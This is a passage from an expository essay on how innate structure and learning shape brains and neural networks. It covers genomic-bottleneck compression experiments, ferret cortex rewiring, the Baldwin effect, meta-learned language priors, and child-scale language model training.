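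In very small nervous systems, by contrast, the genome can have room to specify every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A complete table of which neurons connect to which would have 302² = 91,204 entries. At one bit per entry, the worm's genome, which can carry about 2 × 10⁸ bits, has some 2,000 times the capacity needed. Zador treats the worm as a case where the genome can encode a look-up table, although having room for a table doesn't prove that the genome contains one.

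A more important limit on the argument is that 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits are needed to specify an arbitrary wiring diagram, and wiring with a pattern takes fewer. For example, the short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies every connection in a grid of any size. The arithmetic therefore shows that evolution can only produce brains that a fairly short recipe can build, not that genes leave most connections to experience or chance.

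Biological recipes for wiring a brain seem to depend partly on cell types and the molecular markers on cell surfaces. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron, and the genome stores, for each ordered pair of types, the probability that two such cells connect. At ten bits per probability, the million pairs would take up ten million bits, or one six-hundredth of the human genome, however many neurons the brain has. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a computer model that works on this principle. With such a recipe, genes determine the overall pattern of connections, but the exact wiring differs slightly between individuals.

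### A small network that generates a large one

A grid is easy to describe but not much use, so Shuvaev and colleagues wanted to know whether compact rules could also produce a network that performs a task well before it has any experience. They used a large artificial network, the p-network (for "phenotype"), to perform the task and a small one, the g-network (for "genome"), to hold the wiring rules. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, which stands in for the molecular tags on a real neuron. To build the p-network, a program gives the g-network the labels of two neurons at a time, and the g-network outputs the weight of the connection between them.

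The genome doesn't have to store the labels, since a program can count through them. N neurons need labels of log₂ N bits, so the smallest g-network grows with log N, while the number of possible connections grows with N². In one version for recognising handwritten digits, each g-network for a layer of weights had two hidden layers, of 30 and 10 units. A g-network of the same design with 37-bit labels would have about 2,600 parameters and could assign a weight to every pair of neurons in a brain of 10¹¹ neurons. It could produce only a tiny fraction of all possible brains, and there is no guarantee that any of them would work.

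The researchers looked for useful wiring by alternating between the two networks. First the p-network practises the task for a while. The g-network then learns to predict the weights that resulted, and its predictions help to set the p-network's starting weights for the next round. The aim is to minimise J = E₀ + λH, where E₀ is the p-network's error before it has any training of its own, H is the complexity of the g-network, and λ sets how much complexity counts. In practice the researchers chose a size for the g-network and then reduced the error. In the image experiments, they did this for 500 rounds and tested p-networks that came straight from the g-network:

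| Task | Parameters in p-network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct when fully trained without compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

A random network gets 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the weights of a compressed digit network, its accuracy also fell to 10%, so its performance depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their distribution. The method also worked for two video games. In BeamRider, a shooting game, a network produced by a g-network about 3,500 times smaller played almost perfectly from the start.

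Zador had argued in 2019 that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured wiring, but the compressed networks in this experiment didn't learn faster than a network with random weights. On the colour photographs, they started ahead and then improved along the same curve as the random network.

Results on new tasks were mixed. A g-network that had learned about handwritten digits produced a p-network that learned pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a random one did. Transfer from the colour photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better. Copying every weight from the old network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the g-network did equally well with 92 times fewer numbers. When only the first layer came from the old task, the g-network's version reached 50% correct after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for directly copied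 weights. Passing on the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. This makes sense if early layers respond to features that many kinds of picture share, while late layers are specific to categories such as cats and airplanes.

The researchers also trained a simulated cheetah to run. Without compression, the cheetah often moved forward in odd ways, such as flipping over and sliding on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally. When the researchers then made gravity 50% stronger, the compressed network did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed network took much longer because it had to unlearn its odd ways of moving. This is the best evidence for Zador's suggestion that the bottleneck is a regulariser, a constraint that discourages a learner from fitting accidental features of its training. But 4.9-fold is mild compression,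 and the main comparison used only four training runs.

A human genome would need to compress a brain's wiring by a factor of hundreds of thousands, whereas these networks were compressed by factors of hundreds or a few thousand. The photograph network also kept its convolutional design throughout, so its engineers supplied some innate structure that the compression figures don't include. The training method also copies the results of learning back into the genome, which real organisms can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that natural selection can have a similar effect, because if learning a behaviour quickly is an advantage, selection may gradually make it inborn. The experiments are good evidence that compact and useful wiring rules exist for these tasks, but they don't show how easily natural selection could find such rules.

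In a follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to networks that reuse parts, as brains do. They trained the networks on tests of short-term memory. In one test, the network sees a stream of binary digits and has to report whether the last two contained an odd number of ones, then the last three, and so on. For each longer stretch, the network adds a copy of the same module. The researchers compared two ways of connecting the modules. Direct training gives every connection its own weight, so a network with modules of 80 neurons needs 243,200 weights to handle 40 digits. In the other method, a g-network with three layers of 16 units generates the weights, and its size hardly changes as modules are added.

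The g-network's connections were very similar across modules, while directly trained connections were not. When modules were small, the generated networks were also less affected by random changes to their weights. These results support Zador's view that a bottleneck favours parts that a brain can reuse. But the tasks were simple, and each module's output weights still needed training, so this network had less inborn ability than the ones Shuvaev and colleagues built.

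### The case for a general learner

The genome's small size could also support the opposite conclusion. If it has no room to list knowledge, perhaps we evolved a good way of learning and get the rest from experience. One of Zador's own examples of a compact rule suggests this: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays as well as possible. The rule fits in a sentence, but a network that followed it would get its skill from practice.

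*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that animals under tighter genomic limits will be more adaptable after birth, because learning has to make up for what the genes can't specify. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies a similar idea by passing rules for changing connections through the bottleneck, instead of the connections themselves.

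Comparisons between species give this reading some support. Humans have large brains and rely on learning more than almost any other animal, yet the human genome is about average in size for a mammal. But genome size is a poor measure of inborn knowledge. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours, and nobody thinks it has 40 times as much inborn knowledge. Zador takes the lungfish as a sign that our genome could have been much larger, so its small size may be an advantage. This is speculative, since a longer genome doesn't necessarily contain more useful information.

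Better evidence for a general learner comes from the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Zador notes that its visual and auditory parts have quite similar wiring, and that neuroscientists have long speculated that the whole sheet consists of copies of one basic circuit. If they are right, the genome could describe the circuit once, and its copies would learn to process sights in one place and sounds in another.

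Mriganka Sur's laboratory tested this by changing the input. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) describes surgery on ferrets one day after birth. The surgeons removed a midbrain area that normally receives fibres from the eyes, and they cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received visual signals from very early in its development, before the fibres from the thalamus had reached their final positions.

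The rewired auditory cortex came to resemble visual cortex in several ways. Auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, but Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found a two-dimensional map of the retina instead. Sharma and colleagues found that neurons in the rewired cortex responded to lines at particular angles and were as selective as neurons in normal visual cortex. Neurons that preferred the same angle also formed patches, as they do in visual cortex, but the arrangement was less orderly. Visual cortex had 4.5 "pinwheels" (points around which all the preferred angles are arranged) per square millimetre, while the rewired cortex had only 1.1.

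The ferrets could also use the new pathway to see. Researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light processed by the normal side. They then presented a light that would be processed by the rewired side. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, a ferret that experienced this light as a sound should have gone the way it had learned for sounds, but the ferrets went the way they had learned for lights. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex largely abolished their responses to lights on that side, which is good evidence that they were using that cortex to see them. They could even distinguish some patterns of stripes, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

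Nativists can draw on *Against cortical reorganisation*, in which Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept the results but deny that the auditory cortex learned a new kind of computation. They think it applied a generic operation, detecting a signal, to an unfamiliar input. The behavioural test required the ferrets only to detect lights, so it didn't show that they used the new map of angles. They also point out that the ferret researchers themselves had suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Mature cortical areas differ in their molecules, cells and connections, and Makin and Krakauer think this inborn blueprint limits what an area can do at every age.

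So the dispute is partly about what to call a shared ability. If the two areas perform the same operation, the genome doesn't need separate instructions for seeing and hearing, which is much of what the advocate of a general learner wanted. But that operation is itself innate structure, as is convolution, which also works on more than one kind of input. The less orderly map may mean that auditory cortex has inborn features that visual input can't override, although Sharma and colleagues note that the rewired cortex also received its signals mostly from a different type of retinal cell. The experiment compared two sensory areas, so it doesn't show whether the same circuit would learn about objects, number or grammar without further help.

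### What fits in six billion bits

The genome is too small to list a mammal's wiring connection by connection. That agrees with Elman and colleagues' doubts about inborn representations in the cortex, but it doesn't rule out specific inborn knowledge. Listing the worm's 7,000 synapses, at about eight bits each, would take some 58,000 bits, or one part in 100,000 of the human genome's capacity. The human genome therefore has room to specify many circuits of that size exactly, alongside general rules for the cortex, provided that development can carry out such precise instructions. A newborn's bias towards faces might need far less. The arithmetic is compatible with both core knowledge and a general learner. The competence animals show early in life counts against a learner with no specific inborn abilities, and would do so even if genomes were unlimited in size.

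Turing hoped that the program for a child's mind would be much shorter than the program for an adult's. The genome gives this some support, since its six billion bits are tiny compared with a description of an adult brain's connections. But a short program can still be very hard to find, and Zador points out that the genome evolved over the lives of quadrillions of animals. He therefore thinks it is misleading to compare the training of an artificial network only with what an animal learns in its lifetime. A network that starts from random weights also has to get from its training data whatever an animal would have inherited, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name as "supervised learning".

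## Searching for a good starting state: evolution, meta-learning and synthetic pretraining

Instead of starting a network from random weights, researchers can look for a better starting state. Evolution produced good starting states for animals by selecting among an enormous number of them. Researchers have copied this search on a small scale. They have also looked for shortcuts, because the full search would take far more computation than anyone could run.

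### Learning inside evolution

Dupoux and colleagues describe evolution and learning together as one problem with two nested loops. In slightly simplified notation:

- At birth: (w₀, M) = Init(φ)
- At each step of life: wᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, wᵢ, environment)
- Across generations: choose φ to make L(w₀, w₁, …, w_K) as small as possible

The parameters φ correspond to the genome, and Init turns them into a newborn learner. The symbol w covers everything in the learner that experience can change. M controls this learning and stays the same for life. The life ends after K steps, and L scores it (lower is better).

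L depends on the whole sequence from w₀ onwards, so a learner that performs poorly for a long time can score badly even if it ends up very capable. The same pressure led Zador to expect inborn ability in animals. The people running the search would design only the score and the environments. At present, researchers do nearly everything else too. Turing imagined a single experimenter doing this work, and Dupoux and colleagues regard ordinary research as AI's outer loop, since teams try architectures and training recipes, publish what works and build on each other's results.

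The inner loop gets feedback throughout a life, but the outer loop gets only one score, at the end. If a learner makes a million updates and scores badly, the score doesn't show which parameters in φ were responsible. Dupoux and colleagues think the search would need millions of simulated lives, each with learning over millions of data points, or at least 10¹² data points in total. They also say that the usual methods for two-level problems have severe problems with large networks. They suggest starting with simple environments and making them more varied and less predictable over the generations.

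### How learning can guide evolution

Simulating each life takes more computation when it includes learning, but learning can also make the outer search easier. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that abilities animals first have to learn can become inborn over many generations, even though no animal passes on what it has learned. Hinton and Nowlan gave the first computer demonstration of this Baldwin effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

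They imagined an organism whose neural network has 20 possible connections. The network is useful only if all 20 are set correctly, and a network with 19 correct settings is no better than one with none. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. A 1 sets the connection correctly, a 0 sets it incorrectly, and a ? leaves a switch that the organism can set for itself. The organism learns purely by guessing. It sets all its switches at random on each trial and stops if it finds the right combination.

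Turney's *How to Shift Bias* gives the other numbers. Each generation has 1,000 organisms. In the first generation, each gene has a 25% chance of being a 1, a 25% chance of being a 0 and a 50% chance of being a ?. Every organism gets 1,000 guesses. One that succeeds after i guesses has a fitness of 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. A child takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after that. It inherits a ? as a ?, whatever the parent learned.

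A single 0 makes success impossible. In the first generation, the chance of having no 0 is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so only about three of the 1,000 organisms can succeed at all. Among organisms without a 0, the fitness formula gives these averages:

| ? genes (the rest are 1s) | Chance that one guess succeeds | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
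| 0 | no guess needed | 20 |

Without learning, all of these organisms except the last would have a fitness of 1, unless their remaining genes happened to be right. With learning, each additional 1 in the genome shortens the search, so selection can favour a partly correct genome and evolution can improve it step by step.

The 0s soon vanished from the population. After 50 generations about 55% of the genes were 1s and 45% were ?s, and a typical organism, with eleven 1s and nine ?s, had an expected fitness of about 11.6. Hinton and Nowlan's explanation for the surviving ?s was that an organism can learn the last few settings almost at once, so it gains little by inheriting them. The table supports this for the last five ?s, but going from nine to five raises expected fitness by almost eight points. So many ?s remained partly because 50 generations were too few. Turney reports that when Harvey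 ran the model for 500 generations, the ?s kept declining, although random drift stopped them from disappearing.

In Turney's terms, a ? is a weak bias and a 1 is a strong one. He recommends that a program searching for a good bias start with a weak one and strengthen it gradually. This advice makes sense only if the environment is stable.

The simulated organisms can also recognise success without having learned to. Hinton and Nowlan say in a footnote that this ability must come before the Baldwin effect. Even their most flexible learner, with twenty ?s, therefore starts with something equivalent to a goal.

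### Can evolution find the needle without learning?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem, partly because 50 generations of 1,000 organisms try at most 50,000 of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible genomes. They also argued that if a perfect genome did appear, mating would break it up before it could spread, since by their calculation a perfect organism would have less than one perfect child on average.

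Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that the second reason is wrong. Suppose a perfect organism mates with a random one. If only the last gene comes from the random parent, the child has a 1 in 2 chance of being perfect. If the last two do, the chance is 1 in 4, and so on. The average over all 19 possible cutting points is about 1 in 19. But a perfect organism has a fitness of 20, so it mates about 20 times for every time an ordinary one does, and has slightly more than one perfect child on average. In larger populations the average approaches two, so a perfect genome spreads quickly once it has appeared.

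When Santos and colleagues ran the search without learning, again with 1,000 organisms, the perfect genome took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. With about 10,000 organisms it was almost certain to take over eventually. These runs began with half of all genes correct, which makes the perfect genome easier to reach. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) likewise gives evolution without learning a reasonable chance only if the share of correct genes at the start is high enough, say above 40%.

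A fair comparison also has to count the guesses. A thousand organisms with 1,000 guesses each can test a million combinations per generation, and Santos and colleagues found that about 100,000 organisms without learning do equally well. One additional organism is therefore worth about ten guesses, so Hinton and Nowlan's claim that a guess can be almost as useful as a new organism now seems too strong. But learning could still be more efficient, because a guess takes far fewer resources than a new organism.

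The size of the benefit depends on well-chosen parameters. An average organism in the first generation has ten ?s, giving 1,024 combinations, and gets 1,000 guesses. With 30 genes and the same number of guesses, Santos and colleagues found that even an unlimited population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork (1990) found that networks evolved fastest on a pattern recognition task with an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly with too little or too much.

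Cooperation can also build such a hill. In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) replaced the guessing with groups of four organisms, and a group succeeded if, for each gene, at least one member had the right form. The average number of correct genes rose quickly from 6 to 16, then slowly towards 20. Both models need some reward for a partial solution.

The Baldwin effect is a sound mechanism, but Hinton and Nowlan's simulation can't show how much it has contributed to real brains. They said that it matters little if small genetic changes already improve fitness step by step, and Santos and colleagues knew of no clear example of the effect in nature. Shuvaev and colleagues rely on something like it to defend copying learned weights back into an artificial genome, so their defence is plausible but unproven.

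### Learning how to learn a language

Evolution depends on useful mutations arising by chance. If a learner adjusts its weights in small, smooth steps, an engineer can instead calculate how changing the starting weights would have affected the result. Meta-learning often uses this calculation, which gives the outer loop a direction for adjusting every weight and therefore far more information than a single score.

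Suppose a learner has one adjustable number, and each task is to match a target that is either 4 or 6. One training step moves the number halfway to the target. A learner that starts at 0 gets to 2 or 3, which leaves an error of 2 or 3. A learner that starts at 5 gets to 4.5 or 5.5, which leaves an error of only 0.5. The outer loop tries a starting number on many tasks, measures the error left after the training step, and moves the starting number in the direction that would have reduced this error. The starting number settles at 5, which doesn't solve either task but lets the learner find each answer quickly.

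McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), used this method to give a network a preference for certain kinds of language. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis, and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had built a Bayesian learner for formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" produces AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. English has a similar pattern in phrases like "under the vase on the table in the library". Their learner's prior favours languages with short descriptions.

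McCoy and Griffiths wanted to move this preference into a recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. In each of 25,000 episodes, their program:

1. drew a language from a prior of this kind, along with some training strings and some test strings;
2. made a temporary copy of the network and trained the copy on the training strings;
3. measured the copy's errors on the test strings;
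4. adjusted the original network's weights so that its next copy would learn this language better.

The researchers then tested the network on 56 languages it had not seen during these episodes. It needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an identical network with random starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. The network took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days.

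The benefit for English was much smaller. The researchers trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between. The prepared network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The difference was larger for small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text, which scored 51.2 with the preparation and 57.4 without it. The preparation helped most where English resembles the formal languages. For example, the prepared network did better on phrases nested inside phrases. When the researchers removed such sentences from one of their grammar tests, its advantage shrank, and it scored 73.3% against the ordinary network's 73.2%.

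*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) argues that the network has acquired a favourable starting point rather than a prior. In the example with the targets 4 and 6, after ten training steps towards 6, a learner that started at 0 is within 0.006 of the target and one that started at 5 is within 0.001, so the starting point hardly matters any more. A Bayesian learner would still weigh its prior against the evidence, however long it thought about the same examples.

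Their experiments support this criticism. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after between 6 and 15 passes through the training strings, depending on how many there were. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network kept improving on the training strings but got worse on new ones, most clearly for languages with a great variety of strings. They also object to the original test, which covered only the 25 most common strings of each language. In one of the languages, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network got a perfect score on the original test, but it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As and ended longer strings too early. The Bayesian learner had found the rule itself, which works for any length.

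McCoy and Griffiths's network did far more than memorise. After learning from only ten strings, none with more than four As, it correctly ended strings with up to 51 As. Their method clearly produces a good starting state for learning from a few examples in a short time. Whether that state is a prior matters when learning continues for longer. A newborn's wiring is also a starting state, and if a good start wears off with training, an animal that learns for years would need some way to protect it, which critical periods might provide.

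### Evolving what a learner wants

McCoy and Griffiths searched for starting weights, but an outer loop can also search for other parts of the starting state. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used one to search for drives. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. He asked which additional rewards the program should receive at each stage of training, and whether evolution would produce the same order in which human motives seem to mature.

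The additional rewards are stand-ins for three such motives:

- Agency, an early infant's pleasure in making something happen, pays 1 whenever the agent's action changes its position, its direction or what it is carrying.
- Novelty, the older infant's interest in new things, pays 1/√N on the Nth visit to a state, so it fades with familiarity.
- Reactivity, an adolescent's sensitivity to reward, pays more the closer the agent is to its goal.

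The total reward at time t is the task reward + 0.003 × [α(t) × agency + β(t) × novelty + γ(t) × reactivity]. The agent gets the task reward only when it succeeds, and gets more for a quick solution. Each of the weights α, β and γ is set at five points in training and changes steadily between them, so a complete schedule is 15 numbers.

Four evolutionary algorithms searched for good schedules, with 12 candidates per generation for 15 generations. The program scored each candidate by training a new agent on that schedule and measuring its average task reward over 50 test episodes. It then trained ten agents on the winning schedule, differing only in their random seeds. In the DoorKey task, the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a square. In KeyCorridor, it must go through three rooms and pick up a ball.

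| Rewards during training | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Evolved with L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved with CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved with xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The reverse order | 0.000 | 0.628 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0.000 | 0.000 |

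Every evolved schedule began with novelty as the strongest added reward, and none followed the human order. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba concludes that what works best in a computer may differ from what works best in biology, though he warns that his tasks and rewards are vastly simplified.

The evidence for the evolved schedules is weak. The largest gain on DoorKey, 11.4%, is the best of four attempts and only about one and a half times its standard error, with ten agents per condition. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba omitted significance tests because he thought the sample might be too small. The final test also used the same 50 episodes as the search. On KeyCorridor, the search never improved on its first batch of candidates, so evolution contributed very little. Two of the algorithms arrived at schedules with the same proportions, but their agents averaged 0.902 and 0.755. That difference must come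 from the overall strength of the rewards or from chance.

The failure of the human order is also hard to interpret. All three hand-made schedules scored zero on DoorKey, whatever their order, so the problem may be the strength of the added rewards. Because an agent receives the agency and reactivity rewards at every step, it may learn to wander near its goal instead of finishing the task.

The study shows how much computation the outer loop can require. Testing 12 candidates in each of 15 generations takes up to 180 complete training runs, or 360 million steps on DoorKey, to choose 15 numbers for a world of 36 squares. Better results are possible with more resources. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba cites work by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues in which an outer loop found the learning rule itself, and that rule did better than standard hand-designed ones on tests that the search had not used.

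### Practice on made-up material

An engineer can improve the starting state with much less computation by leaving out the outer loop. The engineer chooses artificial material that might teach useful habits, trains the network on it once, and then moves on to real data. McCoy and Griffiths distinguish their method from this kind of pretraining, in which a network simply learns something that gives it a head start. Their network learned how to learn, because the outer loop evaluated its starting weights by how well copies of it learned new languages.

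In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Michael Hu and colleagues tried the method that needs less computation, using formal languages. They worked with transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. McCoy and Griffiths had found that their own method worked less well on transformers. Hu and colleagues expected a formal language to help if it contains dependencies like those in natural language and a transformer can learn its rules. Some of their languages consisted of matching brackets. In "( [ ] )", the square brackets sit inside the round ones, much as one clause can sit inside another. In "( [ ) ]", every bracket still has a partner, but the pairs cross.

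Languages with nested or otherwise hierarchical dependencies did help. A one-billion-parameter model that would otherwise have trained on about 1.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text reached the same loss with a 33% smaller token budget. The bracket strings reduced the loss more than the same amount of extra ordinary text did. Parts of the network that formed during the bracket training also remained important for the model's later grammar.

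These results show that some of what a language model needs from text has nothing to do with words or their meanings. But two-thirds of 1.6 billion tokens is still far more than a child hears. The researchers also chose the brackets because they already knew a good deal about the structure of language, so their knowledge took the place of an outer loop.

*Procedural Pretraining*, which Liangze Jiang and colleagues released in 2026, extends the idea to strings from other simple algorithms and to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They report that training first on a small amount of such material let a model reach the same loss on web text with 55% of the original data, with smaller savings on code and mathematics. Neither project shows whether the benefit would hold for models of commercial scale, which train on so much text that they may learn the same things from it anyway.

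Synthetic training data for vision can imitate retinal activity that occurs before birth. In the 2023 preprint *ReWaRD*, Benjamin Cappell and colleagues trained convolutional networks on simulated retinal waves. The networks developed features similar to those in the first visual area of the primate cortex, and the waves helped later learning about as much as an established pretraining method did. This fits the proposal that retinal waves prepare an animal to see, although it doesn't prove that brains benefit from them.

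Even training on random noise can prepare a network to learn. Standard training sends error signals backwards through a network using the same weights that carried the signals forwards, which real neurons probably can't do. An alternative sends the errors back through separate, fixed connections, but it learns more slowly. Jeonghwan Cheon, Sang Wan Lee and Se-Bum Paik reported in 2024 that training such a network on random inputs with random labels aligns its forward weights with the backward ones, after which it learns real tasks about as fast as a network with standard training. Noise contains no information about the world, so in the terms of Aw and colleagues, it improved the learning machinery without adding content.

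### What it would cost to rerun evolution

All of these methods search a tiny space or start from a good human guess. One could instead try to repeat what evolution did. In the 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation that would take. The report forecasts when AI could transform the economy, using several quantities from biology as rough guides to the computation needed. The largest of these is the evolution anchor.

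The calculation multiplies the time since the first nervous systems by the amount of computation that all nervous systems performed at any one moment. The time is at least 600 million years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a tiny worm, whose nervous system does the equivalent of 10⁴ arithmetic operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at a time. That gives

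10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second = 10⁴¹ operations.

For comparison, she estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations, and evolution took 10¹⁷ times as many. A computer with a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would match one human upbringing in about 17 minutes but would need about three trillion years to match evolution.

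Each factor could easily be off by ten times or more, and there are reasons to think the total overestimates what engineers would need. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than intelligence, and most of those worms lived and died without adding anything to the design of a brain. Engineers can select for the ability they want, stop testing a hopeless candidate early and start from designs that already work. They can also calculate which way to change the starting weights, as McCoy and Griffiths did.

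There are also reasons to think the total is too low. It counts only nervous systems, but a simulated animal also needs a body and a world to live in, and these could take more computation to simulate than a worm's few hundred neurons. In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so our own history would look the same to us whether evolution nearly always produces intelligence or does so on one planet in a trillion. A single rerun of 10⁴¹ operations might therefore well fail.

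Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount evolution used is almost no guide to the amount engineers will need. He seems right about the exact figure, and Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast. But the estimate still rules out getting a child's starting state by copying evolution's search at full size. An artificial outer loop has to be many orders of magnitude more efficient, or people have to supply much of the starting state themselves.

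## Learning language from as many words as a child hears

How much of a learner's starting state people have to design depends on how much it can learn from experience. Language is a good test of this because researchers can count the words a child hears and train a network on the same number. It is also the area where nativists have argued longest for specialised innate structure.

### Millions of words against trillions

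A child hears roughly two to seven million words a year, including overheard speech. From this estimate, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child hears 24 to 84 million words by the age of 12. The amount of speech that adults address directly to children can differ by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups.

Language models train on far more words than a child hears. The table compares the training data of three models with 84 million words, the top of that range. Where developers report only tokens, the table uses three-quarters of a word per token.

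| Model | Words of training text | Multiple of 84 million |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | over 3 billion | over 35 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | about 1.5 trillion | about 18,000 |
| Qwen3 (2025) | about 27 trillion | about 320,000 |

Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. A child who heard seven million words a year would need almost four million years to hear that much language. Developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish their totals.

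These figures exaggerate how much text grammar requires. Yian Zhang and colleagues found in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021) that language models encode most of the tested grammatical features after training on 10 to 100 million words. The models needed much more text for common-sense knowledge, a good deal of which a child can get by looking at and handling things. But a network receives text already divided into words, while a baby has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound.

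### A rule that the examples leave open

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which Noam Chomsky made famous, starts from the claim that children reliably learn grammatical rules that the sentences they hear don't determine. Something in the child must therefore favour those rules, and Chomsky concluded that part of grammar is innate. It is hard to deny that children have some inductive bias, since every learner needs one, but researchers disagree about whether it has to be specific to grammar.

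The standard example is how English speakers turn statements into questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child who hears many such pairs could settle on either of two rules:

- Move the first "is" to the front.
- Move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

Both rules work for every simple sentence, but they produce different questions from "The dog that is barking is hungry", where the first "is" belongs to the clause describing the dog. The first rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" and the second gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Children seem to choose the second rule, even though it requires them to group words into phrases and clauses, while the first only requires counting along a string of words.

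Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested this in 1987 by having 30 children between three and five ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions. An experimenter would say, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The children made plenty of mistakes, such as saying "is" twice, but none of the kind the first rule predicts. Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine found a few such errors in 2008, so the preference is strong but not perfect.

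Julie Legate and Charles Yang searched records of speech to two children and found that fewer than one in a thousand of the questions would rule out the first rule. Children might also learn from less direct evidence. In *The Learnability of Abstract Syntactic Principles* (2011), Amy Perfors, Josh Tenenbaum and Terry Regier gave a Bayesian learner a sample of speech to one child and a choice between grammars with and without phrases. It chose the grammar with phrases because that grammar described the whole sample more compactly. But the researchers had supplied both kinds of grammar, so the learner only had to choose between them.

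A neural network could weaken the argument more seriously if it started without a built-in preference for rules about phrases, learned from the amount and kind of language that children hear, and then formed the right question from sentences unlike those in its training. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues ran this test in *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (2023), using transcripts of adults talking to children. Their networks learned to predict this speech well, but the questions they formed fitted the first rule better than the second. The researchers concluded that learning from text alone requires stronger biases than standard networks have.

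Later results are less discouraging for a general learner. Shikhar Murty and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial question-formation data, and some learned the second rule if training continued long after they could handle the training examples. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (2026), Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 10 to 50 million words of child-appropriate text. The transformers showed signs of the right generalisation for question formation and several other disputed rules, even without direct examples, but they generalised more weakly than children do and needed more data. Adding three biases inspired by human cognition didn't help with these rules.

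### A competition with a word limit

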